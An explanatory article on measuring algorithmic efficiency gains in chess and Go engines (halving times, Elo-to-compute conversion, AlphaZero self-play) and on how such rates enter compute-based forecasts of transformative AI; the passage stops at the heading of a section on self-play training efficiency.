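# Whether efficiency gains in game-playing AI generalize to forecasts of the compute needed for transformative AI

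## What is algorithmic progress, and how do forecasts use it?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the reduction in computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance as researchers find better methods. A task that once took a roomful of computers can then be done with a few. Computer scientists have tracked these gains for decades in chess programs and equation solvers, and more recently in neural networks.

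Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Several forecasts of when it will arrive estimate how much computation it would take to build, and then when someone will be able to afford that much. The date depends partly on how quickly better methods lower the cost. Chess and Go are attractive sources of data because their records go back decades, but it takes judgment to separate the contribution of better methods from that of faster hardware.

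### Counting computation

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers use to train AI, performs roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI. That is about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in a year. A training run of $10^{23}$ FLOP, about the size of the one behind the language model GPT-3 in 2020, would take one H100 a little over three years.

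Those $10^{23}$ FLOP are an example of training compute, the computation a developer uses once to produce a trained system. Play-time compute is the computation the finished program uses to choose each move or answer. A chess program given a minute per move instead of a second uses about sixty times as much play-time compute and plays better because it can search further ahead.

Play-time compute can substitute for training compute, but only up to a few factors of ten. *GATE* assumes that ten to a hundred times more play-time compute improves performance as much as about ten times more training compute. At the upper end of that range, a system trained on $10^{30}$ FLOP and given a hundred times more play-time compute performs like one trained on $10^{31}$ FLOP. This matters for game data because people wrote most of the rules in older chess programs by hand, so nearly all the computation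 happened at play time, whereas forecasts of transformative AI are mostly about training.

Performance needs a unit as well. Chess has Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. If the stronger player leads by $D$ points, that player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score 76%, and one rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. Only the differences between ratings within the same pool of players are meaningful, so two players rated 2,800 on different lists may not be equally strong.

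### Measuring the fall

Measuring algorithmic progress requires holding performance fixed. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their target was the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. AlexNet put the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection. They trained newer networks only until each matched that figure, and counted the FLOP used. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had. It took 22 times fewer passes through the pictures, and each pass used half as much compute.

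A 44-fold gain over seven years means that the required computation halved about every 16 months. This interval is called the halving time, or equivalently the efficiency doubling time. The estimate depends partly on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had reached almost its full accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain. They also looked briefly at the computation needed to run trained networks and found that it fell 18-fold in five years, a halving time of 15 months. This is some reason to think that the efficiency of training networks and the efficiency of running them improve at similar speeds, though it rests on very few data points.

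A halving time applies only to a particular performance level. For image classifiers judged on their first guess, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%, a more than tenfold difference within the same field and on the same test.

Nobody can measure a halving time for a level of performance that no system has reached. Hernandez and Brown give an example from Go. Enlarging DQN, an earlier program that learned Atari video games, until it matched AlphaGo, the first program to beat top Go professionals, could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used. A record that begins with AlphaGo misses that saving. Nobody has built transformative AI, so forecasters can't observe how fast the compute it requires is falling and have to take the figure from something that already exists.

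Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2020, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP today counts as $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2020 terms. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They rightly called this the more speculative part of their paper. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to one well-known forecast, reports that the growth trend behind the 300,000-fold figure was too steep.

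### From a halving time to a date

A compute-requirement model dates transformative AI by when available effective compute reaches an estimated requirement. It has four steps.

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative system with today's methods. This is the hardest step. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, took the human brain as a guide, and the central estimates from a single family of hypotheses ran from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ FLOP.
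2. Project physical compute: how much a developer will be able to buy each year, given the price of chips and the willingness to spend.
3. Project algorithmic progress. It lowers the requirement year by year or, in the equivalent bookkeeping, raises effective compute.
4. Find the year in which the two sides meet.

Write $R$ for the requirement with base-year methods and $C$ for the physical compute available to the largest project in that year. If physical compute grows at a continuous yearly rate $g_c$ and efficiency at a rate $g_a$, effective compute after $t$ years is $C e^{(g_c + g_a)t}$. Setting this equal to $R$ gives the waiting time:

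$$T = \frac{\ln(R/C)}{g_c + g_a}$$

The ratio $R/C$ is the gap. A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so threefold growth a year is a rate of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. A halving time of $h$ years corresponds to $g_a = \ln 2 / h$. The formula captures most of the logic of working models, but they add detail. Cotra's, for instance, represents the requirement as a probability distribution and lets the trends level off, so it produces a probability for each year.

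*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts hardware improvement at 1.5-fold a year, growth in investment at 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency at 3-fold. Together these multiply to a little over 11-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. In the formula, $g_c = \ln(1.5 \times 2.5) \approx 1.32$ and $g_a \approx 1.10$. If the gap is ten billion, chosen here only as a round number, then $\ln(10^{10}) \approx 23.0$ and the wait is about nine and a half years. If algorithms stopped improving now but hardware and investment kept growing at the same rates, the wait would be about 17 years.

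Differences in halving time compound quickly. Over ten years, a 36-month halving time yields about a 10-fold gain in efficiency, while a 13-month one yields about 600-fold. The two halving times are the ends of a range that Cotra gave, relaying an adviser's reading of Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields, including chess and Go. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints the passage.

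How far the choice moves the date depends on the other term in the denominator. For the same ten-billion-fold gap, the wait in years comes out as follows:

| Halving time | Physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year | Physical compute doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 14.8 | 39.9 |
| 13 months | 11.7 | 23.3 |
| 7.6 months (3-fold a year) | 9.5 | 15.9 |

If spending keeps growing at its recent rate, replacing the slow halving time with the 13-month one brings the forecast date forward by about three years. If growth in physical compute slows to a doubling every two years, the same change brings it forward by more than sixteen years. Investment cannot outgrow the economy forever, so any forecast that extends far enough ahead eventually depends on its assumed rate of efficiency improvement.

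### Rate, returns and shape

The formula treats $g_a$ as a constant that is the same at every scale of computation and does not depend on research effort. Each of these assumptions is questionable, so a modeller can take more from chess and Go than a single value for $g_a$.

The simplest thing to borrow from games is the rate of progress. The modeller estimates a halving time from the game record and enters it as $g_a$. This assumes that the compute needed for transformative AI falls at the same yearly rate as the compute needed to play chess at a given strength. But that yearly rate combines the effects of how hard the problem was, how many people worked on it and how much progress they had already made.

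A modeller who distrusts the calendar might borrow the returns to research effort instead: the percentage gain in efficiency that a one percent rise in effort eventually yields, usually written $r$. *GATE* uses a standard equation from the economics of growth for this. With $S$ for algorithmic efficiency and $I$ for investment in research,

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda}$$

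The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and $\theta$ is a constant. When $\phi$ is positive, each gain makes the next one harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much progress speeds up when more money or people are put into the problem at once. If effort $I$ stays constant, efficiency $S$ is close to $(\phi\theta I^{\lambda} t)^{1/\phi}$ after a long time. One percent more effort therefore eventually raises efficiency by about $\lambda/\phi$ percent, and that ratio is $r$.

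If research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows $r$ times as fast. Two fields with the same returns can therefore progress at very different rates. With $r = 1$, efficiency grows 5% a year in a field whose research effort grows 5% a year, and doubles every year in a field whose effort doubles every year. Returns therefore seem more likely than rates to carry over from chess to other fields, provided someone can measure the effort that went into chess. The value of $r$ also matters if AI takes over the research itself. In the usual model, if $r$ is above 1, each round of improvement then speeds up the next. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that published estimates of $r$ for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

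The shape is the curve that relates compute to performance. In chess, it would show how many Elo points a program gains when its computation doubles, and whether that gain shrinks as programs get stronger. The curve does not include time or the number of researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the shape separately from returns. It uses one function to convert effective compute into the length of task an AI system can complete, and a separate equation to describe how research raises efficiency.

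Effective compute makes sense as a single multiplier only if a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the reduction grew with scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. In that case, an efficiency figure measured on small systems would be wrong for large ones.

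The curve also determines how much AI can automate before effective compute reaches the requirement. In *GATE*, the share of economic tasks that AI can perform rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, from a threshold to the point of full automation. The gap between those two points is highly uncertain, so the model's users choose it from a wide range of values.

The case for borrowing from games may differ for each of these. One could reject the chess halving time because too few people worked on chess, but still use the chess estimate of returns. One could also accept that Elo rises smoothly with computation, but doubt that a point of Elo corresponds to anything in a task like running a laboratory.

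Forecasters look to games because the direct evidence is poor. Epoch AI finds that the error bars on published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Short records are part of the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly on around a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply an implausible gain of more than 200 million-fold a year. Chess and Go offer decades of data on one scale, so a single unusual pair of programs distorts the trend less. But a game has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and much of the work that would make AI transformative has neither, so it is unclear whether the rate, returns or shape of progress measured in games applies to that work.

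## How fast has the compute needed to play chess and Go fallen?

In direct comparisons of old and new chess programs, the halving time for the compute needed during play ranges from about ten months to nearly four years. Most of that variation seems to come from how strong the play had to be in each comparison. There is less data for Go, and the estimates are rougher.

A chess program, or engine, uses its compute to look ahead through possible sequences of moves and to estimate which side stands better in the positions it reaches. The compute needed grows quickly as the program looks further ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at every turn, where looking four half-moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. Most chess positions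 offer 20 to 40 moves, so the number of positions grows even faster in chess.

A large part of writing a good engine is therefore deciding which moves to skip. Stockfish, a free program that has been at or near the top of the rating lists for over a decade, skips nearly all of them. Its developers report that version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves at each step on average when it looks 50 half-moves ahead. According to *Useful data*, a page of measurements on the project's wiki, Stockfish 10 (2018) has to search about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 (2024) to reach a depth of 49 half-moves, but only about 7 times as many to reach a depth of 20. Depth is a poor proxy for strength, since the two versions skip different moves, but tests of actual playing strength also show that the saving grows with the level of play.

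### Estimates from rating lists

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades. Grace drew partly on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, where the top year-end rating rose by about that much a year from 1985 to 2007. L. Stephen Coles estimated in 1994 that programs had gained roughly 40 Elo a year since 1960. These gains came from both better programs and faster machines, so Grace looked for evidence of how much the machines alone contributed.

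The evidence on how much Elo a program gains from a doubling of speed was messy. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other, changing only how far they looked ahead. Each extra level added around 200 Elo between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Searching one level deeper requires about six times the speed, so a doubling added about 77 Elo in the lower range. Later data suggested a smaller gain. In 2008 the Swedish list moved to machines with twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 Elo. Grace estimated that the cores and the operating system accounted for most or all of this, leaving 0 to 30 Elo for the doubled speed. A rule of thumb on forums was that doubling the speed added 60 Elo.

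Grace concluded that hardware accounted for about half of all progress, but called the underlying estimates very noisy. If software accounted for the other half, it added 25 Elo a year. The compute needed to reach a given Elo rating would then have halved every 2.4 years if each doubling of compute adds 60 Elo, or every 3.1 years if it adds 77.

A cleaner test from the same era gives a similar rate. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, ran its 1995 and 2010 versions on the same hardware and found the newer one 360 Elo stronger. He also found that doubling the hardware's speed added about 80 Elo. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, combined these figures with a thousandfold rise in computer speed, which would add about 800 Elo, and attributed two-thirds of the improvement to hardware. Hyatt thought both Elo figures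 were too large but trusted their ratio. Taken at face value, a 360 Elo gain is equivalent to 4.5 doublings of speed, so the compute needed for a given strength fell 23-fold over fifteen years, halving every 3.3 years. Crafty was no longer among the very best programs by 2010, so the best software had probably improved faster.

Thompson and colleagues attributed much less of the progress to software. They collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of computing power. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in Elo, leaving 12% for algorithms and everything else. Programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year. On the fitted line, the growth in computing power accounts for about 34 of those points. If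 the remaining 4 points all came from better algorithms, the computing power needed for a given Elo would have halved about every 20 years.

Using that figure would be a mistake. Programs and computers improved together, and a line fitted to Elo and compute alone cannot separate their effects, so the slope for compute includes the contribution of better methods. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, describing the contribution of computing power as implicitly including the algorithm changes needed to harness it. They also measure computing power in chess by positions searched per second, which goes up when a programmer writes faster code for the same machine.

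The slope is 73 Elo per doubling of compute, close to the figures for Belle and Crafty. But the Belle figure held only for programs below 2,000 Elo, and each doubling adds less at higher levels. A slope that stays at 73 up to superhuman play must therefore reflect a good deal of software progress.

### Tests with old and new programs

Testing a single program with different amounts of compute avoids this problem. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, did this with Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. Hippke ran about 10,000 matches in which it played slower copies of itself and older engines that anchored the ratings. Hippke simulated slower machines by capping the number of positions searched, then used old benchmark results to match each cap to a processor and each processor to a year.

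Stockfish 8 reached 2,850 Elo, about world champion Garry Kasparov's rating in 1997, on the equivalent of a 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov that year, had 480 chips designed only for chess. Hippke estimated the modern software's advantage at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or a little over ten years of hardware progress.

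The dates in this experiment are less certain than the ratings. Hippke revised them the following year in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), replacing general speed ratings with measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors. This moved the date of the hardware needed to play at Kasparov's level from 1994 to about 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached that level on the hardware of the time around 2006, ten years before Stockfish 8. The compute needed therefore halved every 18 months if it fell a hundredfold over those ten years, or every 12 months if it fell a thousandfold. The hundredfold figure fits the revised dates better, because desktop processors did not become a thousand times faster between 1997 and 2006, though even a hundredfold may be too high.

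*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano 2021) offered prizes for a comparison with an old program, suggesting Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. From curves Hippke produced, Christiano estimated that a team with Stockfish 8 could have matched the 1995 winner using about 50 times less compute. That is 5.6 halvings in about 21 years, or one every 3.7 years. Christiano preferred Stockfish 8 to newer versions because those contain a small neural network, and a comparison of compute used during play leaves out the compute used to train it. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning in 1995 by well over a thousandfold, so by this measure hardware contributed more than software.

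The opposite experiment is to give an old program more compute until it keeps up with a new one. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) first tried Rebel 6, a strong 1990s program, against a current Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. It was 1,129 Elo behind on the rating lists, which implies one draw in about 2,200 games, so just measuring the gap would have taken days of computing.

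Hippke settled for a shorter interval and found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. That is five halvings in about eight years, or one every 19 months. Over the same period, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, so software improved more than hardware, the reverse of the result for Fritz.

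All of Hippke's games in this test lasted 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected the result to hold for longer games, but later measurements suggest that the saving grows with game length. According to the wiki page *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 (2021) needs about 6 times as much thinking time to match Stockfish 17 (2024) in games of ten seconds a side, and about 16 times as much in games of a minute a side. These ratios imply that the compute needed halved about every 15 months for the shorter games and just under every 10 months for the longer ones. The wiki's published match results go only as far as giving Stockfish 14 eight times as much time, at which point Stockfish 17 was still winning the one-minute games, so the figure of 16 appears to be an extrapolation. In their release note for Stockfish 17, the developers use the more cautious figure, promising users analysis at least six times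 faster at roughly the same quality.

Hobbyists have run more lopsided matches. In *The future of computer chess*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, mclane, syzygy and jefk argued in October 2025 about a test of Fruit 2.1, a leading program from 2005, against a version of Stockfish from April 2020, before it used a neural network. Both ran on 2020 hardware, and Fruit lost heavily despite having a thousand times as much time. A more than thousandfold reduction in compute in just under fifteen years means a halving time below 18 months. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, another TalkChess post, Stockfish 18 had nine seconds a game plus a small increment, and Houdini 6.03, a top program of 2017, had a hundred times as much. Stockfish won 65.5 to 34.5. These are forum posts, and the Houdini match had only a hundred games, but ordinary measurement error is unlikely to explain such large margins.

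| Older program | Newer program | Level of play | Saving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz, 1995 | Stockfish 8, 2016 | 1995 computer champion | 50-fold | 3.7 years |
| Crafty, 1995 | Crafty, 2010 | Between the two versions | 23-fold (from Elo) | 3.3 years |
| PC programs, about 2006 | Stockfish 8, 2016 | Kasparov in 1997 | Roughly 100-fold | 18 months |
| Fruit 2.1, 2005 | Stockfish, April 2020 | Stockfish on a thousandth of the time | Over 1,000-fold | Under 18 months |
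| Stockfish 3, 2013 | Stockfish 13, 2021 | Stockfish 13 in very fast games | 32-fold | 19 months |
| Stockfish 14, 2021 | Stockfish 17, 2024 | Stockfish 17 in ten-second games | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Stockfish 14, 2021 | Stockfish 17, 2024 | Stockfish 17 in one-minute games | 16-fold | 10 months |

### Why stronger play gives a faster rate

The slow rates in the table come from older programs and weaker play, so either the period or the level of play could explain them. The last two rows separate these explanations. They have the same programs and dates and differ only in thinking time, yet the saving almost triples.

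Hippke's second study of Stockfish 8 helps to explain this. Hippke let the program search 17.5 million positions per move, which gave it a rating of 3,302, and then repeatedly halved that number. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 Elo, and the first four lowered it by 97 in total. The last four, from about 68,000 positions per move to about 4,300, lowered it by 899. Individual steps are noisy, since the early ones rest on only 100 games each, but the overall increase in losses is too large to be due to chance.

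Suppose a programmer finds a trick worth 100 Elo at every level. The size of the efficiency gain depends on where on this curve someone measures it. To gain 100 Elo without the trick, Stockfish would need more than 16 times the compute at the top of the curve, but only about 23% more compute at the bottom.

Some of the flattening must come from chess itself. Two engines that rarely make mistakes draw nearly every game, so extra compute can do little to improve their results. Some of it also seems to come from how programmers tune their engines. Houdini 3, an engine from around 2013, gained at least 70 Elo per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gains fell below 70 Elo at around 1 million. In the discussion under the study, Hippke pointed out that Stockfish's developers test their changes in very fast games, because they can't play thousands of long games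 after each edit. A program tuned that way may play unusually well with little compute and so gain less from more.

Christiano splits progress in chess engines into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Rating lists can separate the first two after a fashion, but the third needs a pair of matches. Write $c_{\text{old}}(L)$ and $c_{\text{new}}(L)$ for the compute that an old and a new engine need to play at level $L$. The saving at that level is

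$$s(L) = \frac{c_{\text{old}}(L)}{c_{\text{new}}(L)}$$

One match is at $L_0$, the level the old engine reached on the hardware of its time. There, $s(L_0)$ measures how much software improved at the job the old programmers were trying to do. The other is at $L_1$, the level the new engine reaches on new hardware, where $s(L_1)$ also includes adaptation. The ratio $s(L_1)/s(L_0)$ is the gain from adaptation. Christiano illustrated this with invented numbers. If the new engine could beat the old one on 1% of the old hardware, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete, better software would account for a hundredfold gain and adaptation for another hundredfold.

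For Fritz and Stockfish 8, $s(L_0)$ is about 50. Nobody knows $s(L_1)$. Rebel's thousand defeats suggest that an old engine may not reach modern strength at any practical speed, so the saving at that level has no measured upper limit. As Christiano notes, $s(L_0)$ probably understates the saving programmers could have achieved, because hardly anyone still works on making engines play well on 1995 computers.

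If a chess team in 1995 had received twenty years of software progress overnight, it could have matched its existing performance with 50 times less compute. That factor is the natural one for estimating how a sudden burst of research would affect a project with fixed hardware. A compute-requirement model depends instead on how fast the compute needed falls at a level of performance far above anything today's methods reach. In chess, the equivalent is the compute Fritz would need to match Stockfish's strength. The relevant rate is therefore the fast one at the high level, but chess cannot provide a measurement of that rate over a long interval.

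The boundary between better software and adaptation is debatable. On an earlier page of the TalkChess thread, Vinvin, mclane and chrisw discussed how to divide the credit, and chrisw wanted a separate share for algorithms that only became possible with more memory. *Useful data* includes a partial test of how much memory matters. Engines keep a table in memory of positions they have already examined. Shrinking that table from 64 megabytes to 1 lowered Stockfish 15.1's rating by about 48 Elo in one-minute games, and shrinking it from 256 megabytes to 1 lowered it by about 95 Elo in four-minute games. These losses are noticeable but far too small to explain a thousandfold saving. In the later exchange, syzygy argued that the 2020 Stockfish would have run comfortably on a 2005 computer with 512 megabytes.

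Testing is harder to dismiss. Ed Schröder, who wrote Rebel, added it to chrisw's list, describing it as playing huge numbers of fast games to find out which changes help. Syzygy, who defended the software side throughout, agreed that fast computers had made this possible. Some of the improvement credited to software in the matches therefore came from compute that developers spent on experiments, which a comparison of the compute used during play does not include.

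### Converting Elo into compute

Most chess data come as Elo gains, so anyone who wants a halving time from them needs an exchange rate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, take one from Stockfish's developers. For an Elo gain of $\Delta E$, the gain in efficiency is

$$\text{efficiency gain} = e^{\Delta E / 143}$$

The 143 matches a measurement on the Stockfish wiki, in which making the program 1% faster added 1.43 Elo in one-minute games. A 1% speedup raises the natural logarithm of speed by about 0.01, so an increase of 1 in the logarithm corresponds to 143 Elo. Doubling the speed raises the logarithm by 0.69, which corresponds to 99 Elo.

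Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 make a good test because Hippke gives both a direct measurement and two Elo gaps for them. They are 631 Elo apart in the Stockfish team's own matches between versions, and 379 apart on CCRL, an independent list that rates many different engines against each other. Dividing each gap by 143 and exponentiating gives gains of about 82-fold ($e^{4.41}$) and 14-fold ($e^{2.65}$). Over eight years, these correspond to halving times of 15 and 25 months. The direct measurement gave a 32-fold gain and a halving time of 19 months.

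Both steps in calculating the direct result have problems, so the fact that it falls between the two conversions is not a good reason to trust it. First, an Elo gap depends on the conditions under which it was measured. Matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences, probably because the versions judge positions in much the same way, so the one that looks slightly further ahead wins more consistently than it would against an unrelated program. On a rating list with many engines, each program's rating depends on its results against all of them.

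Opening positions matter almost as much. Top engines draw most games that start from a balanced position, and draws shrink the rating gap between them. In an example from Stockfish's developers, 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws give the clearly better engine a lead of only about 60 Elo. Testers therefore use openings that favor one side. In the wiki's one-minute games, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo with such openings and by 72 Elo with more ordinary ones.

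Rating gains shrink with longer thinking time too. On the rating site Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 429 Elo between version 8 and version 15 in games of eight seconds a side, 326 in one-minute games and 290 in games of over two minutes. The gains that developers announce are also somewhat larger than outside measurements. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) lists official gains for Stockfish 9, 10 and 11 that add up to about 145 Elo, while the Computer Chess Index shows a combined gain of between 104 and 131 for the same three releases.

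The exchange rate between Elo and speed is no more stable than the Elo gaps. The wiki recommends it only for speedups below about 5%, and an 82-fold gain is far outside that range. In an older test on the same page, Stockfish with eight times as much time beat itself by 218 Elo in one-minute games, while the rule predicts 297. If Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had fitted their constant to that match, it would have been about 105, and the 379 Elo gap on the independent list would convert to a 37-fold gain, close to the direct result. For ten-second games, the wiki gives 2.10 Elo for each 1% of speed. That implies a constant of 210, at which the 631 Elo gap would convert to only a 20-fold gain.

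The constant also changes as programs get stronger. In five-second games with openings that favored one side, 20% more time added 38 Elo to Stockfish 7 but only about 25 Elo to Stockfish 15. The same effect bends Hippke's curve, and it makes the rule understate recent progress. For Stockfish 14 and 17 in one-minute games, the rule converts the 164 Elo gap to a gain of about 3-fold and the 72 Elo gap to a gain of less than 2-fold. The wiki's estimate, based on giving the older program more time, was 16-fold.

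Time odds avoid most of these difficulties because they give a ratio of compute directly, without an Elo scale. The result still depends somewhat on the openings. In the ten-second games, Stockfish 14 needed somewhat more than six times as much time to draw level when the openings favored one side, and between four and six times as much when they did not. But that difference is much smaller than the gap between factors of 14 and 82. Where a direct match exists, it deserves far more weight than a conversion from Elo.

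### Go

Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the number of extra pieces the weaker player may place on the board before the game begins. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades. Grace's sources were a prize challenge against strong teenage players, the ratings of programs on an online server and the recollections of people in the field. Progress was often uneven. In the prize challenge, the smallest handicap with which a program could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another point it stayed the same for three years. On the online server, developers could use any hardware and tended to use bigger machines for important tournaments, so those ratings mix the effects of software and hardware even more than the chess lists do.

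To estimate the hardware share, Grace used experiments with programs that choose moves by playouts, which are quick simulated games from the current position to the end. The programs prefer moves that tend to win these games. Doubling the number of playouts added around 100 Elo in the middle of the range, so a program beat a copy of itself with half the compute about 65% of the time. The gain shrank with further doublings, as in chess. Grace judged that hardware accounted for around half of progress in Go as well.

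The halving time for Go can only be estimated roughly. European Go ratings set one rank, roughly one stone, at 100 points. If software added half a stone a year and doubling compute added about one stone, then software halved the compute needed about every two years. This estimate treats European rating points as equivalent to the Elo points in the playout experiments, although the European system uses a different formula.

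One of those experiments also shows how much software could vary within a single year. A 2008 study compared MoGo, then one of the best programs, with a much weaker one called FatMan. FatMan needed 1,024 playouts per move to match MoGo with 64. That 16-fold difference equals eight years of progress at the rate just estimated, although the two programs' playouts may not have used the same amount of compute. A record of the best program each year could therefore change a lot when a single team joined or left.

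Thompson and colleagues repeated their chess analysis for Go. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo, nearly the same as in chess, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation in strength. Programs had gained 84 Elo a year since the 1970s, and their computing power had nearly doubled every year since 1990. On the fitted line, that growth in computing power accounts for about 71 Elo a year. The remaining 13 or so would imply that the compute needed for a given strength halves in nearly six years. This estimate has the same flaw as the chess one, and it also compares Elo gains since the 1970s with computing growth since 1990.

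Go also had a clear break in method, which may be part of why compute explains less of its progress. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which uses playouts to decide which lines of play to explore further, and programs soon reached the level of a strong amateur on a small board. The data also include AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, which owed much of their strength to training done before the game. The regression measures compute as the machine's speed in operations per second, so it leaves out the computation used for that training.

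## What changed when programs learned by playing themselves?

In self-play, a program learns from games against copies of itself, and most of the computing happens during this training, before the program plays anyone else. Forecasts of transformative AI are mostly about training compute, so the efficiency record of self-play programs is more relevant to them than that of classical chess engines. But the self-play record covers only a few years and starts with an abrupt change of method.

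### The AlphaZero loop

The standard example is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no examples of human play. At its core is a neural network $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. For a board position $s$, the network produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$, which runs from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win:

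$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The network produces these outputs without looking ahead, and the program improves on them by searching. It plays out many short continuations from the current position, favoring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. At each new position, it runs the network again and uses the resulting value to update its estimates for the moves that led there. If a promising move turns out to allow a strong reply, its estimated value falls and later continuations favor other moves. At the end, the share of continuations that began with each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than $\mathbf{p}$.

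The program chooses moves for both sides this way until the game ends and the rules supply the result, $z$. Every position in the game now comes with two things to learn from: the search's preferences $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the result $z$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those the search produces, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games, which produces better targets.

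The loop works because searching makes the same network much stronger. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small program of this type and rated it against Stockfish 13. Without search, the program played at 1,658 Elo. When it searched 100 continuations per move, it reached about 2,450, and with 100,000 it reached 3,251.

### From play to training

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate AlphaZero's training games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The finished program played on four TPUs. In chess, it overtook the 2016 champion version of Stockfish after four hours of training, and at that pace the whole run took a little over nine hours. If all the chips are counted as equal, generating the training games took as much compute as playing about 700,000 moves at the match speed of one minute per move.

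AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. But AlphaZero used far more computation per position, because it ran a large neural network on each one, and neither figure includes training, so the roughly 900-fold difference doesn't measure a gain in efficiency.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training compute and the compute a program uses during play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how much each one searched during play. On the largest board, ten times more training compute made up for about fifteen times less play-time compute, until the program was barely searching. This ratio is within the range that *GATE* assumes for AI in general,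 though Jones measured it on a single small game.

Within one method, strength also rises predictably with training compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes earlier work which found that Elo grows with the logarithm of training compute in Hex, and later work which found the same in Connect Four and Pentago, another small board game. The compute needed for a given Elo is therefore at least well defined for these programs, and one can ask how fast better methods have reduced it.

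### How much less training the later programs needed

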